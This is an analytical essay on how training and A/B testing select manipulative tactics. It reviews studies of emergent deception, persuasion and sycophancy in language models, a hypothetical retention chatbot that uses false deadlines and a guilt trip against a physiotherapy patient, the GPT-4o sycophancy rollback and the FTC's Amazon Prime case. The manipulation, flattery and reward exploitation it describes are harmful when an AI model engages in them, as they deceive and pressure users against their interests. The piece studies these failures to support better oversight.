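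Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested for dishonesty directly by checking whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. A Llama model trained on wrong maths scored 34.3 for honesty about facts, compared with 56.9 for one trained on correct maths. On a test about spreading disinformation, however, wrong maths had the opposite effect. More bad training data also didn't always increase deception. A Llama model's deception rate was 25.7% when its otherwise ordinary training set contained no bad medical advice, 30.6% when bad advice made up 30% of the set, and 26.7% when it made up 50%.

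### Does persuasion spread?

Experiments on persuasion are more relevant to the chatbot, since it learned to keep customers, not to give bad advice. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutors were rewarded mainly for how much that probability rose over three exchanges.

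When the juror started out sceptical, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model. The prosecutor went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues then gave the trained models two jobs they had not been trained for, persuading someone to view a house as a seller and advising a patient as a nutritionist. In both jobs, the models invented substantially more claims than before the courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled.

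That is fairly good evidence that a habit learned by persuading one kind of listener can appear with another. But the listeners were models, as was the judge that decided what was invented, and the nutrition test had only 28 conversations. The inventions were also not all tactics. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising when the evidence didn't support their own inventions, so some of the increase may have come from a loss of accuracy.

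Training a model on honest persuasion can make it try to persuade people on subjects where a developer wouldn't want it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. They then had simulated users express doubt about various claims, without instructing the model to persuade them. The model tried to talk users into conspiracy theories 59% of the time, up from 23% before training. The rate rose from 0 to 4% for claims that almost everyone would consider harmful, and hardly changed for controversial topics such as abortion (78% before, 77% after). Steering the original model's activations, even with a direction built from examples of persuasion, had no consistent effect. The experiment measured only attempts to persuade, not whether they succeeded.

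In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Training a Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. The issues came from a different study than the training arguments, so the skill seems to have carried over to new subjects. Further preference training, on pairs in which one argument had changed people's minds more than the other, added almost nothing (0.03). The model had first been trained on conspiracy websites because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and the results may not hold for models without that history.

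Training a model's manner can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on them. Compared with the original models, the warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when users said they were sad, and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so training in general wasn't the cause. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a standard safety test wouldn't have caught the problem.

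A trait can spread even when no training example shows it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yet among roughly 260,000 pairs of replies, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them.

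The source of the replies explained this result. In much of the data, the "better" reply came from a large Qwen model and the "worse" one from a tiny Qwen model, and the large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. The labels did not depend on anyone's reaction to being agreed with. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels. OLMo 3 had apparently learned from faint traces of the large model's character in replies about other things.

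This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy was present before preference training. They also found that the examples used for imitation and for preference training were about equally sycophantic on average. But the two studies measured different things, and Vennemeyer and colleagues warn against assuming that a result for one kind of sycophancy holds for another.

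### Behaviour that spreads only to similar situations

Sometimes a trained behaviour carries over to one related situation but no further. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on behaviour that was appropriate in its training context. One set of 1,000 examples advised keeping and sharing research data, and another described choosing animals by sex for breeding. The researchers then asked the models about the personal data of app users and about equal treatment of men and women.

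The share of misaligned replies about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. On gender equality it rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned replies more than 2% of the time. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause. According to Bakman and colleagues, the models represented the two kinds of question similarly before training, so training changed how they handled both.

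Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o nearly disappeared after a little training on correct advice from an unrelated area. Here, by contrast, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, though adding examples from the affected area did. A trained behaviour can also be limited to one kind of person. The model that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated only the users on whom manipulation worked.

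The subscription firm's chatbot could well treat "I'd like to stop my treatment" like "I'd like to cancel my subscription" because the requests are similar, even if it behaves normally in every other conversation.

### A guilt trip in a health service

Suppose the chatbot learned in training to mention deadlines and to warn customers about what they would lose, but a search of every training chat finds no appeal to guilt. The firm then licenses the chatbot, with no further training, to a health service that runs a twelve-week physiotherapy programme. A patient called Omar writes that his knee is better and he wants to stop. The chatbot replies that his physiotherapist has worked hard for him and would feel let down.

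The guilt trip may be a by-product with no function. If so, training changed weights to make deadlines more common, and appeals to guilt also became more likely because the same weights help produce other replies. OLMo 3's habit of giving in to users shows that a trait can spread this way without being rewarded itself. If the guilt trip is a by-product, guilt's effect on customers doesn't explain why the chatbot used it on Omar.

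But the by-product explanation isn't fully convincing, because the reply fits the situation so well. The guilt trip appears just when someone wants to leave and makes leaving harder, as the deadlines did, whereas the advice to rob a bank did nothing to help a model earn reward for bad car advice. Also, if being new were enough to make a reply a by-product, almost nothing a chatbot writes would have a function, because it seldom writes the same reply twice. The reply could still be a by-product if the fit comes from pretraining, since people have long used guilt on those who want to leave. The firm can check this by giving Omar's message many times to a copy of the chatbot saved before it was trained on cancellations. If that copy appeals to guilt just as often, the later training doesn't explain the reply.

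On the second answer, the guilt trip has a derived function, like the chameleon's new colour. A mechanism in the chatbot takes what a person has written and produces a reply likely to keep them as a customer. Training selected this mechanism because it worked on earlier customers, so even its first guilt trip has the function of keeping the customer who reads it.

A chameleon has a mechanism that fits its colour to its background, but the chatbot may have none that fits its tactics to the person. If it puts the same pressure on everyone who wants to leave, nothing in it is adjusting the tactic. Counting the whole set of weights, or reinforcement learning itself, as the mechanism would imply that the chatbot's correct spelling and accurate directions to the clinic also have the function of keeping people. The health service could test for a mechanism that fits tactics to people by varying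 what Omar says about himself. A chatbot with such a mechanism should tend to use guilt when he mentions that he hates letting people down, and a different tactic when he says he is worried about money.

The third answer is that the function belongs to a general disposition to pressure people who want to leave. Training rewarded earlier cases of this disposition, and the guilt trip is another case, so it doesn't need a derived function. Similarly, a zebra's slightly different pattern of stripes doesn't need a derived function, because it is still a case of having stripes.

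As with urgency, it is hard to decide how broadly to describe the disposition. "Pressures people who want to leave" and "mentions bad consequences of leaving" both cover deadlines and guilt trips, but they predict different behaviour in the health service. Someone who picks the description after seeing the guilt trip can always find one that includes it. Deadlines and guilt trips might also be as separate inside the model as false agreement and flattery are in Qwen3.

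### What would settle it

The three answers make different claims about which property of the chatbot's replies earned the reward, and the firm can look for that property in its training chats. Suppose half its departing customers were bargain hunters and half were long-time users, and that a plain reply kept 6% of each group. Here are three patterns that the chats might show:

| Customer and reply | Only deadlines work | Both kinds of pressure work | The tactic has to fit the customer |
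|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunter, deadline | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Bargain hunter, warning of loss | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Long-time user, deadline | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Long-time user, warning of loss | 6% | 7% | 8% |

In the first pattern, training selected for deadlines. Warnings of loss are also a form of pressure, but they brought no extra reward, so a guilt trip is probably a by-product. In the second, training selected for something that deadlines and warnings share, which supports the general disposition. That support is stronger the more kinds of pressure the chatbot tried and the more of them kept customers. If shaming customers had kept nobody, for instance, "pressure" would be too broad a description. In the third pattern, no tactic works on everybody, and training rewards matching tactics to people, as a derived function requires. Deadlines keep 7% of customers on average in all three patterns,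 so a firm that looked only at that average couldn't tell the patterns apart.

The firm would also need to connect the guilt trip to whatever training selected. It could find the weights that matter most for deadlines and warnings in subscription chats, remove them, and see whether the guilt trips in the health service stop. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which removing a small set of weights lowered a model's sycophancy score from 51.3 to 29.4 on prompts worded like those used to find the weights, and from 52.4 to 31.7 on a different set of questions. Removing random weights had almost no effect. If the guilt trips continued, they would probably come from a separate disposition. If they stopped, the general disposition would become more likely, but a by-product that depends on the same weights would disappear as well, so the firm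 would also need the evidence about reward.

Watching for the disposition would be less reliable than removing it. A sycophancy detector from the same work still worked on new wordings and new questions, but at its original threshold it did no better than chance when users tried to influence the model in a different way. A detector that the firm had set to recognise deadlines might likewise miss a guilt trip.

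If both tactics really kept customers, the general disposition seems the most likely answer for this chatbot, because it learned both to set deadlines and to warn of losses. The case for it would be much weaker if the chatbot had learned only to mention deadlines, since no one could tell from its training chats whether customers stayed because of the deadline or the pressure.

The answer could also change after the chatbot moves to the health service. If the service starts rewarding it whenever a patient stays in the programme, and guilt keeps patients who would otherwise have left, guilt trips will gain a direct function there, even if Omar's was a by-product.

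## Who can stop a tactic before it reaches users?

Several people at the subscription firm handled the countdown timer before it reached all customers. A designer drew it, a manager agreed to test it, and someone made it the default after it won the test. Any of them could have asked whether anything really expired when the timer hit zero. Nobody had that chance with the chatbot's first false deadline, because a customer saw it and training rewarded it before any employee had read it.

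A/B testing therefore seems to give people much more opportunity than gradient descent does to stop a tactic before it reaches users. Whether they stop it in practice depends heavily on what reviewers can see and what their employer rewards them for.

### Where people decide

| Decision | A/B test of a page | Training of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What to try | Designers write each variant | People choose the training text and prompts, but the model writes the replies |
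| What counts as success | Managers choose a metric | Developers choose the reward signals and how much each one counts |
| Whether to keep a change | Someone approves the winner and can read it | Software applies thousands of updates that nobody approves |
| Whether to launch | Usually the same decision | People test the finished model and accept or reject all of it |
| How to undo a mistake | Put the old page back | Put the old weights back or change the model's instructions |

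Approving each update wouldn't help much even if the firm had time for it. An update is a list of billions of tiny changes, and a reviewer can't tell from the list whether the model will use a tactic such as urgency. To find out what training has done, people have to get the model to write replies and then read them. Suppose the firm's reviewer reads 300 transcripts and finds no false deadlines. If the chatbot invented deadlines in 1% of its chats, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But at 1,400 chats a day, even a rate of 0.5% would mean that seven customers a day were given a false deadline.

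Some tactics are also hard to recognise in a single reply. A compliment on a user's business plan may be deserved. A reviewer can tell that it is flattery only by checking whether the chatbot also praises bad plans.

A firm loses more by rejecting a model than by rejecting a page. If it likes the clear price table on its new page but not the timer, it can delete the timer and keep the table. Removing the chatbot's urgency is harder because the same weights also produce its improved explanations of the bill. The firm has to give up those improvements or pay for more training, so its managers have a reason to be lenient.

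### Reading a variant is not always enough

Designers can create a dark pattern without knowing much psychology, because tests supply the details. A designer may know that deadlines hurry people but not how long a fake countdown should last. Customers may panic and leave if it is too short, or ignore it if it is too long. Once a person has thought of the countdown, the firm can test 5, 15 and 60 minutes and keep whichever works best, without anyone deciding how anxious customers should be.

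A reviewer who opens the winning page sees a clock that starts at 15 minutes. Whether the clock is deceptive depends on what happens when it reaches zero, and the page doesn't show that.

A company can also adopt a dark pattern that no one there wanted, if the pattern improves the metric the company uses. Suppose a search engine tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its ads and gets more clicks because some people no longer notice that they are clicking on an ad. A team that looks only at clicks will keep the smaller label. Around 2020 Google changed its labels in a way that made ads harder to tell apart from ordinary results, then withdrew the design after a backlash.

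Automated testing removes some of the remaining checks. With Ascend, nobody planned the winning combination, and a bandit algorithm acts on early results before anyone has looked at them. If a firm also lets a language model write the variants and publishes them without review, people have little more control over its A/B tests than over its training runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure to stop a manipulative model is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated that model for launch.

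The April version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w in the total and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the reward by

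−0.2(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.5w − 0.2

Training therefore encourages flattery only when w is above 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.30, and two changes to the training each raise it by 0.08. With either change alone, w is 0.38 and training still slightly discourages flattery. With both, w is 0.46 and training encourages it, which engineers would miss if they tested the changes only one at a time.

Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it.

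Before launch, OpenAI staff ran automated evaluations of personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

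Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers worried about the change in tone and some felt the model was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a news report on a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found a version called HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, though HH had done best in the A/B tests because users came back more often.

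OpenAI launched the update anyway because it had done well with users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that it had "unintended behavior effects".

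The update went through two kinds of selection. Gradient descent first made agreeable replies more likely within one model. The A/B test then compared whole models, and the more agreeable one did better. Later users got the flattering model partly because it had pleased the people who tried it first, so its launch appears to meet the explanation condition. It is less certain that the A/B test selected for flattery, in Sober's sense, because the new model also had changes to memory and more recent data.

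The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training because both depended on whether users liked the replies. A model that has learned to please users will probably please them in a test too. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the reply. This was true both of the users in the A/B test and of those whose ratings went into training. The expert testers, who did notice a problem, had a different standard. They used OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

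Lambert attributes the decision to launch to researchers' habits. He says developers check something like a hundred or more measurements before a release, and naturally trust those over a colleague's feeling that a model is odd. He considers the launch an error rather than malice, and reports that the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about keeping users. The Decoder, however, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. Both reports could be true, because the people who design the rewards may not be the ones who decide which model to launch.

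### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly and even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying certain models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

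The promise about blocking launches matters most, because in April the testers' doubts had no fixed role in the decision. But the incentive to please users remained. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. In October 2025, the company brought back a warmer tone because users missed it, and the head of ChatGPT wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Even if reviewers now block the worst candidates, users' preference for a friendly chatbot still affects which candidates the reviewers see.

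### Amazon's tests of a clearer page

Reviewers at Amazon could read every word of the pages they approved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout. Clicking an orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" also enrolled them in Prime, and the link to decline was much less conspicuous.

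According to the FTC, designers and researchers persuaded Amazon's leaders to experiment with clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021. Each time, subscriptions fell and the leaders ordered staff to undo the changes. In the 2018 test, a small group of American customers saw a button that offered a 30-day free trial and a link that said "No Thanks". The price and the automatic renewal also appeared outside the fine print. Prime's managers ended the project because it reduced sign-ups. In 2019 a senior vice president, Russell Grandinetti, told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". A clearer page went live in September 2020, but within months Amazon was returning to the old design because Prime was going to miss its financial goals.

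Two groups of employees disagreed partly because Amazon judged them by different metrics. It judged the Prime organisation by the number of subscribers, and the Shopping Design Organization, which studied customers' complaints, partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. When the groups couldn't agree, they took the dispute to Grandinetti, who was in charge of both, and he favoured subscriptions.

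Amazon's tests also compared each clearer page with a page that was already confusing people. Suppose the old page enrols 100 of every 1,000 shoppers, 30 of them without realising it, and a clear page enrols 75, all on purpose. Deliberate sign-ups rise from 70 to 75, but the test shows a 25% drop in total sign-ups. Amazon employees described this problem in an internal memo in 2020 and asked whether leaders would accept a drop in membership to "reset our clarity baseline".

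Amazon's cancellation process, which it called "Iliad" after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, is even closer to the subscription firm's page. To cancel, members using a computer had to click at least six times from Amazon's home page. They also had to get past reminders of their benefits, offers of other payment plans and several buttons that took them out of the process. According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. The subscription firm uses much the same measure.

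These are the FTC's allegations. A jury trial opened in September 2025, and Amazon settled that month without admitting guilt, as AppleInsider reports. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and it estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon must now give customers a clear button to decline Prime, state the cost and renewal terms clearly, and make cancelling easy. The company says it had already made these changes, many of them years earlier.

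If the FTC's account is right, Amazon compared the vague button with clearer wording and kept it because it enrolled more people. Enrolling people is then the button's selected-effects function, whatever its designer intended. The clearer wording may also have put off some people who already understood the offer, so the drop in sign-ups doesn't measure confusion alone. But some departing members told Amazon in surveys that they had never meant to join, which suggests that the button worked partly by confusing people.

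The reviews also make it easier to show intent. According to the FTC, the leaders had read that customers were signing up without knowing it, and an internal document described the page's design as "misdirection". Neil Lindsay, then the executive responsible for Prime, allegedly told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay. He may have believed this, but on Baron's account, an aim and recklessness about the means are enough for manipulation, so a sincere belief that people will be glad later is no defence.

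Human review did not protect customers in this case. Amazon tested honest versions of the page, but people at the company rejected them and kept the misleading one in use. Under the settlement, Amazon can still test many versions, but every version must have a clear way to decline.

### A European rule for techniques that nobody intended

A regulator can order a company to change the wording of a button, but a chatbot's next misleading sentence doesn't exist yet. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act therefore bans certain kinds of influence by AI systems without listing forbidden wordings. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, divide it into four conditions:

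1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads "purposefully" in the ban as covering systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it. A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they exploit the human feedback it trains on. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on its task.

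A system that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance comes close to having deception as a selected-effects function, at least when the improvement comes from deceiving people. The Commission's reading is broader because it includes techniques learned by imitation. Under that reading, the false deadlines that the subscription chatbot learned from sales pages could count even before they had helped retain any customers.

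The law requires a plausible causal link from the technique to people's behaviour and then to harm, whereas the explanation condition requires the technique to be present because of its past effects on people. A regulator who shows that a chatbot's false deadlines push people into harmful decisions therefore doesn't have to show why the chatbot uses them. This makes enforcement easier when the training records are missing, though the regulator may then not know whether retraining will remove the problem.

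The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and limit any significant harm that is reasonably likely. An incidental technique sounds like a by-product, so a history of selection would be good evidence that a technique isn't incidental. But the condition about precautions is a test of negligence, much like Graff's proposal to judge companies by the risks they could have avoided.

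The subscription firm would probably escape the ban, because an unwanted month of membership is not significant harm for most customers. The ban is more likely to cover the health service. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water until some have heart attacks. The ban would apply even if the provider had intended only to promote healthy habits. The health service's case would be similar if its chatbot's guilt trip kept patients like Omar doing exercises that were injuring them.

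Under this rule, OpenAI's position in April 2025 would depend heavily on harm and foresight. The company had discussed sycophancy but had no launch test for it. That would count against OpenAI, though it withdrew the update within days. The Decoder reports that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder doesn't say how many of these cases involved the April update, so they don't establish that the update caused significant harm.

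Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The same analysis describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

American law doesn't always depend on intent either. In the Amazon case, the FTC argued that a violation occurs whenever a consumer doesn't get clear terms or cancellation procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. The agency still collected a great deal of evidence about who knew what and used it in its claims against individual executives.

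### How review changes the verdict

If the subscription firm's reviewer notices the false deadlines in the transcripts and approves the chatbot anyway, somebody at the firm has knowingly chosen to use them, though they had their function before she looked. If she only feels that something is off and doesn't investigate, the firm is negligent rather than deceitful. If she reads a reasonable sample that happens to contain no false deadlines, her approval adds neither deceit nor negligence. A critic who calls the deadlines manipulative then has to rely on their function.

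The disagreement about OpenAI's testers matters for the same reason. If the Model Behavior team clearly warned that the model was sycophantic, the managers who launched it knew, or at least had good reason to suspect, that it was. If the testers felt only a vague unease, the main failing was that nobody had built a test for a known risk. Neither account affects whether training made flattery more common because users liked it.

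A reviewer who blocks manipulative tactics changes what the process selects. If she rejects every page that contains a false statement, however many customers it keeps, the page that goes live is there partly because it contains no false statements. Like a penalty for false statements in the chatbot's reward, this weakens Klenk's charge of indifference, but only if she would reject a page that won its test. If she approves everything, her review doesn't help explain why customers see one page and not another.

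Even a good reviewer can't make up for a reward that strongly favours manipulation. Suppose she rejects 80% of manipulative chatbots and approves 95% of honest ones, and the firm keeps training new candidates until one passes. If half the candidates are manipulative, the chance that the chatbot it launches is manipulative is

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the reward makes 95% of the candidates manipulative, the chance rises to

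(0.95 × 0.2)/(0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 80%

The reviewer is just as careful in both cases. The firm would do better to change the reward than to ask her to read more transcripts.

The firm could also train the chatbot on the reviewer's objections, so that fewer bad candidates reach her. This might work, but it could also teach the chatbot to use forms of pressure that she doesn't recognise, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data. A yes or no on a finished model gives the chatbot much less feedback to exploit than a score on every reply, so the firm should keep at least one review separate from training. OpenAI's sycophancy tests will likewise be more informative about models that the company hasn't trained to pass them.
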